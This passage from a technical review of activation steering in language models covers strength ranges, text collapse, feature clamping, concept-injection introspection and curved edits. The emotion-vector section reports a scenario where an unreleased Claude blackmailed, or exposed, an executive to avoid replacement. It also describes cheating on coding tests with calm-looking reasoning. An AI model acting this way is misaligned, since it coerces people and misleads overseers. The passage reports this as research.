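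How much ability a model loses depends on which test scores the experimenter tries to preserve. Raj chose steering strengths between −2 and 2 times the average steering vector's length at that layer, and limited how much accuracy the model could lose on three multiple-choice benchmarks. With a limit of 1 percentage point, the best choice in 32 of 56 cases was not to steer. Of the other 24, only nine passed when he repeated the behaviour and capability tests on new questions. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 passed, and with 5 points, 43 of 56. The low pass rate at 1 point is partly statistical, because a small sample can't easily rule out a loss of more than 1 point.

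Other abilities fell further at the strengths chosen under the 3-point limit. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6% on average, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell by 10.2 points. The language-modelling loss increased with the edit's length relative to the activation's (rank correlation 0.82). The maths result is less certain, because each condition used only 64 problems and 14 of the 56 declines were clear individually.

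In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) show how much a coherence score can miss. They gave Llama-3.3-70B system prompts telling it to be dishonest or dismissive, then tried to restore honesty or compassion by steering. A uniform edit added the same vector to the activations at every token. Two targeted methods edited only the tokens whose activations fell on the misaligned side of a boundary. One moved those activations to a fixed target, and the other reflected them across the boundary.

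For each method, they chose the setting with the highest trait score among those that kept at least 90% of the normal coherence. Trait and coherence scores run from 0 to 100:

| Goal and method | Trait | Coherence | MMLU points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty, no edit | 24 | 94 | – |
| Honesty, uniform edit | 75 | 89 | about 13 |
| Honesty, fixed target | 77 | 87 | about 16 |
| Honesty, reflection | 62 | 89 | about 3 |
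| Compassion, no edit | 25 | 88 | – |
| Compassion, uniform edit | 78 | 87 | about 7 |
| Compassion, fixed target | 75 | 91 | about 4 |
| Compassion, reflection | 71 | 95 | about 0 |

The uniform honesty edit kept nearly all of the model's coherence but lowered its score on a broad exam by 13 points. At higher strengths, the uniform compassion edit lowered the model's MMLU score below 25%, which is about what guessing among four options would give. Its average answer also grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000. The limit was 1,024, so most of these answers must have run close to it.

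Targeted edits did not always work better than uniform ones. When steering Llama toward honesty, the fixed-target method lowered the MMLU score more than the uniform edit did, because ordinary exam questions fell near or below its boundary and were edited too. In Qwen3.6-27B, the uniform edit restored honesty best, scoring 80 against 66 and 54 for the targeted methods, with almost the same coherence. Reflection did the least damage overall, but it restored less of the trait in three of the four comparisons.

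Where the edit was applied mattered as much as which method was used. Llama's honesty score was 75 when the researchers applied the uniform honesty edit to both the prompt and the answer, but 38 when they applied it only to the answer. Editing the prompt probably weakens the malicious instruction before the model starts to write. An edit strength that works at one set of positions may therefore be far too weak at another.

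Braun and colleagues found that larger models stayed more coherent and faithful at steering strengths that badly degraded smaller ones, and that steering also controlled the larger models better. They suggest that the extra layers absorb the edit, which fits the damping seen in experiments on small edits. Alternatively, the difference vector may be shorter relative to the activations in larger models, so that the same coefficient makes a smaller edit. Comparing models with edits scaled to the same fraction of activation length would separate the two explanations.

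### Why free text breaks earlier

A fixed-answer test ends after one prediction, but in free text each token becomes input for the next. An edit therefore also affects later tokens through the text it has already changed. A steered model's own sentences can raise the log-odds of the trait further, like the examples that Bigelow and colleagues put in their prompts.

This feedback can make a gradual change look sudden. As an illustration, suppose that the log-odds of a word coming next are −5, plus 1 for each recent use of the word, and that an edit adds 2:

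| Recent uses of the word | Chance of using it next, unsteered | Chance of using it next, steered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 12% |
| 2 | 4.7% | 27% |
| 3 | 12% | 50% |
| 4 | 27% | 73% |

The edit makes the first repetition about 6.6 times more likely, but four repetitions in a row about 430 times more likely. The text can collapse over a narrow range of edit strengths even though the response at each step is exactly linear in log-odds. A linear response to a single question therefore doesn't guarantee a linear range for whole answers.

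Some existing results fit this explanation. In Raj's perplexity test, the model predicts real text, so its own mistakes never become input, and perplexity rose by an average of only 6.6%. When Llama 3.1 had to generate its own text, edits chosen in the same way left up to 29% of its answers unfinished. The comparison is loose because it compares an average over four models with the worst condition in one of them.

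The maths scores are consistent with this. The protected benchmarks require one choice per question, while a maths problem requires a chain of written steps, and an error in any step can make the answer wrong. Arithmetic may instead be more sensitive to steering than the other abilities, without any build-up of errors.

The most useful evidence comes from changing how long the edit lasts. *Generation Collapse in Contrastive Activation Addition Steering* reports that steering only the early tokens reduced collapse while preserving the intended effect. Presumably the opening words set the tone, and the model keeps it without further edits. A continued edit keeps adding to a trait the text already shows. If badly written early text were the only cause of collapse, stopping the edit after the early tokens would help much less.

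Where an edit enters the model also affects grammar. Turner and colleagues found that editing GPT-2-XL at the last point in the residual stream reliably broke the syntax of its output. They suggest that an edit this late bypasses the attention processing that would normally combine it with the context. An edit at that point raises the scores of mostly the same words at every step, whether or not they fit the sentence.

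A small part of a vector can cause much of the damage to generated text. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) removed a vector's component along directions to which the model is unusually sensitive. The vector barely changed (its cosine with the original stayed above 0.97), but the generated text improved in all 25 conditions tested. On harmful requests, the original vector reduced the share of safe answers from 78% to 36% in a Qwen model and from 62% to 24% in a Llama model.

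The steered Llama model's predictions had moved about 19 nats from the unsteered ones, measured by KL divergence. This corresponds to a typical probability ratio of about 180 million, so the edit was probably far outside any linear range. Removing the sensitive component reduced the gap by a factor of three to four. Part of the improvement may therefore come from weakening the edit's effect, which a lower coefficient might also have done.

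### Build-up over a conversation

In a conversation, the same feedback continues over many answers. Herbster and colleagues had a steered copy of Llama-3.3-70B, given the malicious prompt, talk to an unsteered copy that played the user. They ran 20 conversations of 5 turns to test honesty and 40 of 10 turns to test compassion.

All three methods kept the trait in place throughout. With the uniform compassion edit, however, coherence declined over the ten turns, and the share of repeated four-word sequences within an answer rose from about 4% to about 18%. The share rose less with the fixed-target method, and reflection stayed stable. In the honesty conversations, repetition within an answer stayed below 5% for every method, but the uniform edit caused more repetition from one turn to the next.

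Repetition across turns rose in unsteered conversations too, because a longer conversation contains more phrases to repeat. The extra repetition under uniform steering shows that an edit can pass a single-turn test and still degrade a longer exchange. The damage grew even though the strength of the compassion edit was 2 in every turn.

This is the closest thing to a direct test of build-up, but it doesn't isolate the cause. Later answers come after earlier steered text, the model attends to activations that the edit has altered in that text, and the conversation is also longer.

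A cleaner experiment would separate the effect of the text from that of the edit by having an unsteered model continue a conversation written by a steered model, and a steered model continue one written by an unsteered model. If the unsteered model looped, the text alone would be enough to cause loops. If only the steered model looped, the edit would be the cause. If neither looped, but a steered model continuing steered text did, the feedback explanation would be much stronger.

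### Reported usable ranges

The strengths below come from studies that accepted different amounts of damage, so they don't mark a common breakdown point. Each row uses its paper's unit, because converting to a fraction of activation length requires the lengths of both the vector and the activation.

| Study and test | Unit of strength | Usable range or chosen setting | Result there |
|---|---|---|---|
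| Braun and colleagues, readability of summaries | Multiples of the difference vector | −1 to 1 | Fluency at least 0.93 out of 1 |
| Braun and colleagues, sentiment, Llama 8B | Multiples of the difference vector | −1.5 to 1.5 | Similarity to human summaries stable |
| Braun and colleagues, toxicity, Llama 8B | Multiples of the difference vector | None by steering alone | Toxic text starts at about 2; quality drops above 1 |
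| Bas and Novak, 50 behaviours, Llama 3.1 8B | Multiples of the difference vector | Low to moderate within 1 to 20, depending on the behaviour | Coherence falls as strength rises |
| Raj, seven behaviours, four models of 7–8B | Multiples of the average vector length at the layer | Chosen for each case within −2 to 2 | 40 of 55 settings passed again with a 3-point limit |
| Herbster and colleagues, uniform edit, Llama-3.3-70B | Multiples of the gap between the two averages along the vector | 4 for honesty, 2 for compassion | Coherence 89 and 87; MMLU down about 13 and 7 points |
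| Herbster and colleagues, uniform edit, Qwen3.6-27B | Multiples of the gap between the two averages along the vector | 5 for honesty, 3 for compassion | Coherence 93 and 95 |

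## Strength sweeps inside Anthropic's production models

Almost all of these ranges come from open-weight models. Anthropic has also varied steering strength inside Claude models that it offers to customers, which only its own staff can edit this way. In these experiments, strong edits often changed the model's behaviour before they made its writing unreadable.

### Holding a feature above its natural maximum

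Anthropic's early experiments used directions found by sparse autoencoders instead of differences of means. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized model. The largest had about 34 million directions, or features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any given token.

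Clamping a feature holds its activity f at a chosen value c by adding (c − f)d to the activation, where d is the feature's direction. The edit is therefore smaller on tokens where the concept is already present, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector to every token. This difference matters little at high strengths. A token already at the feature's natural maximum receives no edit if c equals that maximum, but if c is ten times the maximum, the edit is 90% as long as it would be on a token where the feature is inactive.

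Templeton and colleagues found a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. In every language they tried, it was the most active feature, on average, in the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article. When they clamped it to ten times its natural maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

The same week, in May 2024, Anthropic put a version with this feature turned up online for 24 hours. Asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll, according to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*. When the programmer Simon Willison asked it to name a pet pelican, it first suggested "Golden Gate", for the bird's orange colour and "beautiful suspension cables" (Willison's *Golden Gate Claude*).

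These answers are fluent and still respond to the question. The prompt still influenced them, even though most of their content was about the steered topic. The mathematics predicts that the prompt would lose its influence under very large edits. Templeton and colleagues rescaled the activations so that their typical length was the square root of the number of dimensions, but Anthropic keeps the model's size secret, so the size of the edit in other units is unclear.

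### One range for 29 features

In *Evaluating Feature Steering*, published later in 2024, Durmus, Tamkin and colleagues measured how such edits affect a model's abilities. They chose 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and politics, and added each one at nine strengths between −20 and 20. For every feature, accuracy on MMLU changed little between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. A test of biomedical knowledge gave a similar result.

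The shared range surprised the researchers. It may mean that the damage depends more on the size of the edit than on the concept. The test was also too coarse to show modest differences between features, because its nine strengths covered a range of 40 and so were 5 apart on average. The researchers estimated accuracy from ten sampled answers per question, which added noise.

Edits within the range still had unintended effects. Raising the "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10%, but it also increased the age bias score by 13%. A feature about opposition to abortion increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points, while a feature about immigrants taking jobs changed them by only 3.9. Some effects were intended. The anti-abortion feature also raised anti-abortion answers by 50 points, and a feature for balanced views lowered bias scores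 in all nine categories tested without reducing accuracy on the bias test.

Durmus and colleagues identified each feature by the text that activates it, and they stress that this need not match what the feature does when someone turns it up. The unintended effects could also come from correlations between the concepts themselves. Changing the prompt had similar side effects. In their appendix, the share of anti-immigration answers ranged from 16% to 51% across five prompts expressing different views on abortion.

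The appendix also shows how the text changed outside the safe range. The model had to complete a sentence that began "I asked the nurse a question, and". With no edit, it offered completions with both "he" and "she". At a strength of 5, it used "she" and added a comment on women in nursing. At 12, it wrote a chatty passage about women in elementary teaching and never mentioned the nurse. That passage had one garbled word but was otherwise readable, so in this example the model went off topic well before it stopped writing fluently.

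### Asking a model about an injected concept

In later experiments, Anthropic asked models to report on edits to their own activations. Lindsey (2025) called the method concept injection in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. For each of 50 words, such as "dust" or "poetry", he recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about" that word, then subtracted the average activation for 100 other words to get a vector. He told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought" into its network and asked whether it detected one, adding the vector while the model read the question and replied.

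The experiment covered strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at a series of layers in nine Claude models, with 50 trials for each combination. A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent and the model reported an injected thought and identified the concept. The report had to come before or together with the first mention of the word, so the model could not have read the concept off its own output. Another Claude model graded the answers.

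Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. For Opus 4.1, strengths of 2 and 4 worked about equally well, and the success rate was highest for edits about two-thirds of the way through the model. The production models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an edit.

The 20% rate comes from only 10 successes in 50 trials, so the true rate could be from about 11% to 33%. Picking the best of many settings also tends to exaggerate the result. A variant of the question gave a similar rate, 18%, so the original result is unlikely to be just a lucky setting.

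### Too weak and too strong

At low strengths, the model usually reported nothing unusual. The strength needed for it to report a concept varied between vectors. In other trials, the model denied having an injected thought, but the edit still affected its answer. With the "ocean" vector, for example, Opus 4.1 reported no injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm.

At high strengths, the concept dominated the model's answer, a state Lindsey calls "brain damage". The "dust" vector made the model describe a speck of dust as if it could see one, and the "vegetables" vector made it reply that fruits and vegetables were good for it. Even stronger edits often produced garbled text.

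As the edit's strength increased, the model mentioned the injected concept more often on unrelated questions, but the number of successful reports rose and then fell. The fall combines two kinds of failure, because the grader rejected both garbled answers and readable ones that ignored the question.

The best layer also depended on the task. In another experiment, Lindsey forced the model to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say it. The model normally called the word an accident, but it accepted the word as its own more often if he had injected the matching concept earlier in the conversation. The injection worked best at a layer just over halfway through Opus 4.1. Injecting at the layer that was best for detecting injected thoughts had little effect. A usable range for one behaviour may therefore not apply to another, even with the same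 vectors and model.

### Detection or a bias toward "yes"

A simpler explanation for the reports is that any large disturbance makes the model less certain, and so more likely to answer "yes" to a question it would normally answer with "no". *Introspection or entropy?* considers this possibility while re-examining concept injection in open models.

Lindsey tested for a bias toward "yes" with 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The edits did not produce more "yes" answers. This control could still miss a bias, because an equal shift in log-odds has almost no visible effect on an answer that starts out nearly certain.

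Another of his results gives a rough idea of the shift. When he asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, an edit at strength 2 raised "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, although just 2 of the 50 answers suggested awareness of the concept. That is an increase of about 1.1 in log-odds. The same increase would raise a 0.01% chance of "yes" only to 0.03%, a change too small to detect with 20 questions.

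There were no false alarms in 100 trials, so the initial chance of "yes" to the main question was probably no higher than 3%. A uniform bias of this size would raise that chance to about 8% at most, which would not explain a success rate of 20%. The bias could still be larger for some questions than for others.

The direction of the edit matters too. Random vectors produced reports only when they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and then in 9 of 100 trials. This agrees with the experiments on small edits, where models responded more to concept directions than to random ones. But at strength 4, reversed concept vectors worked about as well as the originals, and the words the model named in response to the reversed vectors had no discernible pattern. Part of the effect therefore seems to be a response to an anomaly, whatever its content.

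*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment on large open-source models, with supporting results. The models could detect that something had happened even when they couldn't reliably identify it, and they tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". "Apple" was also among the most frequent false alarms in a version of Claude Opus 4 that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals.

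Training also affects the response. None of the base models Lindsey tested, which had not yet been trained as assistants, made correct reports more often than false ones. Macar, Yang and colleagues likewise found in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that detection was strongest when the model was acting as a trained assistant, with no false alarms across a variety of prompts. Lindsey co-authored that paper, so it is not a fully independent check.

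### Moderate anger and strong anger

*Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (Anthropic, 2026) contains the clearest example of a steering effect that reverses while the model's text is still readable. Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, and derived a vector for each emotion from the model's activations on those stories. They then steered the model with these vectors in situations where it might misbehave.

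In one set of scenarios, the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the emails that another AI system will replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. Without steering, an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Steering with the "desperate" vector raised the rate, and steering with the "calm" vector lowered it.

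Steering with anger increased blackmail at moderate strengths, but at high strengths the model revealed the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Blackmail fell because the model took a different harmful action instead.

Competition between possible actions can produce this pattern, in the same way that "ecstatic" overtook "happy" in the three-token example. As an illustration, suppose that each unit of anger adds 1 to the score for blackmail and 2.5 to the score for exposing the affair, and leaves the score for doing neither unchanged. The 22% starting rate is Anthropic's measurement, and the other numbers are invented:

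| Strength | Neither | Blackmail | Exposure | Either harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 22.5% |
| 1 | 54.0% | 41.7% | 4.2% | 46.0% |
| 2 | 24.7% | 51.7% | 23.6% | 75.3% |
| 3 | 5.4% | 31.0% | 63.5% | 94.6% |
| 4 | 0.6% | 9.8% | 89.6% | 99.4% |

The blackmail rate peaks near a strength of 2 and then falls below its starting value, while the combined rate of the two harmful actions keeps rising. As in the three-token example, the log-odds between any two outcomes still change linearly with strength, so this kind of reversal is not evidence that the model's response has stopped being linear.

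### How a reversal differs from collapse

When text collapses, every meaningful behaviour becomes less common because the output no longer describes any action. The coherence score also falls, so a researcher who checks it will see the problem. In a reversal, the output stays coherent and the lost probability goes to another behaviour, which the researcher can detect only by recording what the model did instead.

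The distinction between collapse and reversal affects how to read a safety test. If the anger results had included only a blackmail rate and a coherence score, the strongest edits could have looked harmless. Lowering the strength until the text is fluent again fixes only a collapse, because in a reversal the text stays fluent throughout. Anti-steerable inputs are a third case, in which even the smallest edits move the behaviour the wrong way.

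An edit can also change a model's behaviour while the text stays readable and shows no sign of it. In another test, Anthropic gave the model programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating. Reducing the "calm" activation led to more cheating, along with outbursts in capital letters. Increasing the "desperate" activation raised cheating just as much, but in some cases the model's written reasoning remained composed and methodical.

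Competition between actions could explain the anger result, but a very strong edit might also have impaired the model's planning, so that it didn't account for the leverage it would lose by exposing the affair. A reasoning test at the same edit strength would help separate the two explanations, since competition alone should not lower the model's score.

The anger vector may also represent something other than anger. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that building vectors from stories can't separate an emotion from the situations that usually come with it. If the vector partly represents scenes of public confrontation, a stronger edit could make exposure more likely without changing how angry the character is.

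A stronger push toward a view can make a model express it less often, even when the push comes from a prompt rather than an activation edit. When Durmus and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet a prompt that was generally against abortion, it chose anti-abortion answers 83% of the time. With a prompt that was strongly against abortion in all circumstances, the figure fell to 68%. They used only one prompt for each position, so the exact wording could explain the drop.

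### What outsiders can check

Other developers appear to have published little of this kind about their closed models, so the closest comparison is with small open ones. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that turning up features in Phi-3 Mini, an open model from Microsoft, also lowered its scores for factual recall and reasoning. These results resemble those of Durmus and colleagues, which suggests that the loss of ability isn't peculiar to Claude.

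Repeating an experiment on an open model tests the method, but not the original result. *World Properties without World Models* (2026), for example, applied the procedure behind the emotion vectors to new stories covering 12 emotions, because Anthropic has not released its own. Ordinary word vectors, which have no access to a language model's internal state, matched stories to the right emotion 41% to 51% of the time, against 8.3% for random guessing. Much of the evidence that emotions can be decoded may therefore reflect associations between words. That weakens the case for calling the direction an emotion, but not the finding that adding it to Claude changes the model's behaviour. Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, look for emotion vectors in open-source models, where anyone could repeat the anger experiment.

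The Claude studies are most useful as evidence that a behaviour can rise and then change form while the text stays readable. One well-documented case is enough to establish this, so it matters little that Anthropic chose the model and the scenarios. How common such reversals are remains unknown from these studies. The blackmail experiments also used an unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5, and the released version rarely blackmails anyone, so the measured blackmail rates don't describe the model that customers use.

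The strengths are harder to reuse than the findings. A strength of 5 in the 2024 study multiplies an autoencoder feature, while a strength of 4 in the concept-injection study multiplies the difference between one word's activation and an average. Outsiders can't convert either to a fraction of activation length, but a developer could report that fraction, and how often each outcome occurred at each strength, without releasing a model's weights.

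## Straight edits compared with curved and length-preserving ones

Adding a vector moves an activation in a straight line, so a bad result could come from the size of the move or from its path. To separate the two, researchers move between the same two activations along different paths and compare the model's outputs along the way. If a curved path gives smoother behaviour, the straight path was part of the problem. This conclusion holds only if the edits are otherwise alike, and in several of the studies they also differ in other ways.

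### A curve through the days of the week

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) made the most detailed comparison in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B simple arithmetic questions whose answers have a natural order, such as which day comes four days after Monday. There were 49 questions about weekdays and 84 about months, which form cycles, and 48 about letters and 909 about ages, which form sequences.

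They fitted a curve to the activations in four steps:

1. Record the residual stream at the last token of each question, at layer 28 of 32.
2. Keep the 64 directions in which these activations vary most.
3. Average the activations of all questions with the same correct answer, which gives one point per weekday, month, letter or age.
4. Join the points in order with a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces. For weekdays and months, close the curve into a loop.

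A second curve was fitted to the model's outputs, with each output treated as a list of probabilities for the possible answers plus one for everything else. The weekday outputs also form a loop, because the model gives most of its probability to one day and most of the rest to that day's neighbours. Distances along the two curves correlated at 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months and 0.999 for letters and ages. Straight-line distances between activations correlated less well with the outputs, at 0.89 for weekdays, 0.53 for months, 0.71 for letters and 0.36 for ages.

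Wurgaft and colleagues steered a model from one answer to another by replacing its activation with each of 50 points along a curved or straight path. When the answers were days, probability moved from each day to the next in order along the curve. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that are not adjacent, an effect they call teleportation. Near the middle of the line, words unrelated to the task were sometimes more probable than any single answer.

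They measured how far the outputs strayed from natural ones. At each point they took the output p and the closest distribution q on the output curve, and calculated the overlap Σ√(pq), which is 1 when the two are identical. The total deviation is the sum of −log(overlap) over the 50 points. Dividing by 50 and undoing the logarithm gives a typical overlap for each path:

| Task | Deviation, curved | Deviation, straight | Typical overlap, curved | Typical overlap, straight |
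|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 99% | 98% |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 99% | 98% |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 95% | 87% |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 90% | 76% |

In every task, the straight path deviates from natural outputs 2.6 to 3 times as much as the curved path, but the size of the deviation varies widely between tasks. The straight path between weekdays stays close to natural outputs on average, so its large deviations are presumably concentrated at a few points near the middle. The curved path between ages deviates more than the straight path between weekdays.

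Besides following a different path, the straight edit replaced the whole activation, while the curved edit changed only the part within the 64 chosen directions and kept the rest of the prompt's own activation. This could have helped the curved edit on months and ages. It should make no difference for weekdays and letters, because those tasks have only 49 and 48 activations, which vary in fewer than 64 directions and so leave nothing specific to the prompt outside the chosen ones. Since the ratios are similar in all four tasks, the path probably accounts for most of the gap.

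### Why a straight path can skip days

The days' arrangement in a loop does not fully explain the skipping. Suppose the seven days lie evenly spaced on a flat circle, and each day's logit is proportional to the dot product of the activation with that day's position. The straight line from Monday to Thursday passes between the circle's centre and the positions of Tuesday and Wednesday, so those two days are still the most likely answers at its midpoint. If the logits are scaled so that each day gets 96% at its own position, Tuesday and Wednesday get about 40% each at the line's midpoint, compared with almost 50% each halfway along the arc.

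Now suppose each day has its own direction, at right angles to all the others. Halfway from Monday to Thursday, the activation contains half of Monday's direction, half of Thursday's and none of Tuesday's or Wednesday's, so the model skips those two days. Skipping is therefore compatible with every day having its own direction. Real activations may combine the two arrangements, with the days in a loop in the main two dimensions and each day distinct in several more.

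A straight edit from "Monday" to "Thursday" reaches the same average activation for Thursday as a curved one, so skipping the days in between doesn't matter if the user only wants Thursday. It does matter when the user wants an intermediate amount of something, such as a middle-aged character or mild anger.

The experiment also covers only interpolation between known points. The path runs from 0 to 1 times the difference between the two averages, while much of the collapse in free text happens at larger strengths. The weekday result therefore shows a failure inside the range where straight edits usually keep text readable, and it doesn't explain what happens beyond that range. Neither curve continues past the known points, since going past Sunday leads back to Monday and the curve for ages stops at 100.

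### From outputs back to the curve

Wurgaft and colleagues then reversed the experiment. They chose a path along the output curve, such as Thursday to Sunday, and searched for activations that would make the model produce those outputs. The search began with a straight line and moved ten control points until the outputs matched at 20 places along the path. It used no information about the curve fitted to the activations.

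The line bent toward that curve anyway. On a scale where 1 means that a path lies exactly on the curve, these are the scores:

| Task | Path found from the outputs | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.47 | 0.24 |

This is stronger evidence than the forward experiment that the curve reflects how the model works, because the forward experiment's spline was fitted to pass through Tuesday and Wednesday. The agreement is far from complete, especially for ages. In every task except weekdays, the researchers also added a small penalty on unusual activation lengths to stop the search from using very long activations as a shortcut, so other activations can apparently produce much the same outputs.

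The approach also worked for a layout the model learned only from its prompt. The researchers assigned unrelated nouns to the cells of a 5-by-5 grid and showed the model a long random walk between neighbouring cells. They then fitted a curved sheet to the activations. Moving along the sheet in one direction changed the predicted row but barely changed the column, whereas straight edits made the predictions jump between the endpoints.

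### Curved edits for behaviour

*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested curved edits on targets that developers are more likely to want to steer than weekdays, including behaviours such as power-seeking and tones such as rudeness. The method uses polynomial kernel PCA to describe each activation with about 20 coordinates built from products of its original values. It adds a multiple of the difference of means in those coordinates, then converts the result back to an ordinary activation. A straight step in the new coordinates becomes a curved step in the original ones, with a size and direction that depend on where the activation starts.

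For the behaviours, the scores are the largest increase in the probability of the matching answer, in percentage points. For the tones, they are the increase in a judge's rating out of 100:

| Target | Llama 3.2 1B, curved | Llama 3.2 1B, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, curved | Phi-3.5-mini, straight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
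| Corrigibility | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |

The curved edits did better than the straight ones in seven of the eight fixed-answer comparisons but in only three of the eight free-text ones, with one tie. For Llama, straight edits raised the tone ratings by an average of 49 points and curved edits by 28.

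The largest gaps may be partly due to a weak baseline. Straight edits moved Phi's fixed answers by 3 points or less but raised its tone ratings by 61 to 90, so the fixed-answer test may have needed a larger edit or a better vector. Raval and colleagues searched over several settings for the curved method, including the kernel's type and degree. Straight steering has no such settings, so comparing the two methods at the same edit length would have been fairer.

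They also built artificial activations on spheres of different sizes to isolate the effect of curvature. The methods performed alike on large, nearly flat spheres, but on small, strongly curved ones straight edits carried the points far from the data, as geometry predicts. A straight step at right angles to the radius ends outside the sphere by 3% of the radius if the step is a quarter of the radius long, and by 41% if it is as long as the radius. Shrinking the sphere therefore has the same effect as raising the steering strength. The curved method was stable partly because, in this test, it converted its results back by averaging known data points, which keeps them near the data at any strength.

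Xu, Xu and Wu (2026), in *PersonaManifold*, studied paths between personas instead of single traits. They recorded activations for about 2,000 personas in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, then moved from one persona to another through those in between. These paths gave more consistent intermediate characters than straight lines did. The advantage was concentrated where the two paths differed most, and the methods are equivalent where the surface the personas lie on is flat.

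Some of the benefit attributed to curvature in that study comes from rescaling the directions. In Llama 3.1 8B, straight-line distance correctly predicted which of two personas behaved more like a third in 62.1% of cases, compared with 68.2% for distance along the surface. A flat measure that only rescales each direction by how much the personas vary along it reached 64.3%, accounting for more than a third of the improvement.

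### Turning an activation without lengthening it

Another kind of edit moves along a sphere centred on zero, so it turns the activation toward the concept and keeps its length. Supporters of these rotations expect them to do less damage than addition, which usually makes the activation longer. Aparin and Gaintseva tested this by separating the two changes. They write the edited activation as

y = k·r·(c·s + √(1 − c²)·u)

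where r is the original length, s is the concept's direction, u is the direction of everything else in the activation, and s and u both have length 1. The number c is the chosen cosine with the concept, and k multiplies the length. A pure rotation has k = 1.

Addition can reach the same direction if the strength is set separately for each token. Take an activation of length 100 at right angles to the concept and a target cosine of 0.7:

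| Edit | Part along the concept | Everything else | Total length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Addition | 98 | 100 | 140 |
| Rotation | 70 | 71 | 100 |
| Rotation, 20% longer | 84 | 86 | 120 |

All three edits give the same direction, but pure rotation shrinks everything unrelated to the concept by 29%.

Aparin and Gaintseva first tested where seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters encode truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment, using two datasets for sentiment. Linear classifiers did almost as well on an activation's direction as on the full activation, but were close to chance on its length alone. The assumption behind rotation, that the concept is in the direction, is therefore correct.

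However, keeping the length fixed hurt the model's performance at large angles. At a cosine of 0.7, rotation raised perplexity much more than addition did and reduced MMLU accuracy more. Making the rotated activation 20% longer cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 and changed the concept scores by at most about 2.5 points. An even longer activation might do better, since 20% was the largest increase tested. At moderate angles, rotation gave the highest concept scores.

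Their explanation is that length provides capacity, so an activation kept at its original length has less room for the rest of the context. This is hard to accept as stated, because normalisation gives the next block almost the same input whatever the activation's length. It seems more likely that extra length limits how much later blocks disturb the edited activation when they respond badly to it. Each later block adds an update whose size depends little on the length of the stream, and the same update changes the direction of a longer activation less.

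The study is unusually well controlled, because every method reached the same cosine, either for each token or on average. It tested only one layer per model, three-quarters of the way through, and a few values of k, so it doesn't give a rule for choosing the length elsewhere.

### A strength for each input

Setting the strength α separately for each activation can also help, even if the path stays straight. In *In-Distribution Steering*, Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025) describe the activations associated with the target behaviour by their mean and their spread in each direction. For each token, they choose the largest α that keeps h + αv within the region containing 95% of those activations. If the line never enters that region, they choose the point on the line closest to the region. Both cases can be solved exactly with a quadratic equation.

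In one dimension, suppose activations without the behaviour average 0, those with it average 10, and the allowed range is 6 to 14. The steering vector then has length 10. An activation at 0 gets a strength of 1.4, one at 8 gets 0.6, and one at 16 gets −0.2. The rule is less cautious than its name suggests, since it moves every activation to 14, the far edge of the range, instead of to the middle.

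In free-text tests on six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the adaptive rule produced the target behaviour in an average of 55% of the answers that had lacked it. A fixed strength of 1 did so in 32%, and a strength of 1.5 in 27%. The adaptive rule's text was slightly less fluent, with an average perplexity of 4.7, compared with 4.3 at a strength of 1 and 4.6 at 1.5.

The adaptive edits were also larger in total, so the comparison doesn't show that adapting the strength caused the gain. In Gemma-2-2B, the coefficient averaged over all layers and tokens was 0.12 to 0.33 with the adaptive rule and 0.08 with a fixed strength of 1. The averages were closest on refusal, at 0.12 and 0.08, where the adaptive rule changed 92% of the answers and the fixed strength changed 93% with lower perplexity. Vogels and colleagues used the same two fixed strengths for every model and task, and tuning them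 might have closed some of the gap elsewhere.

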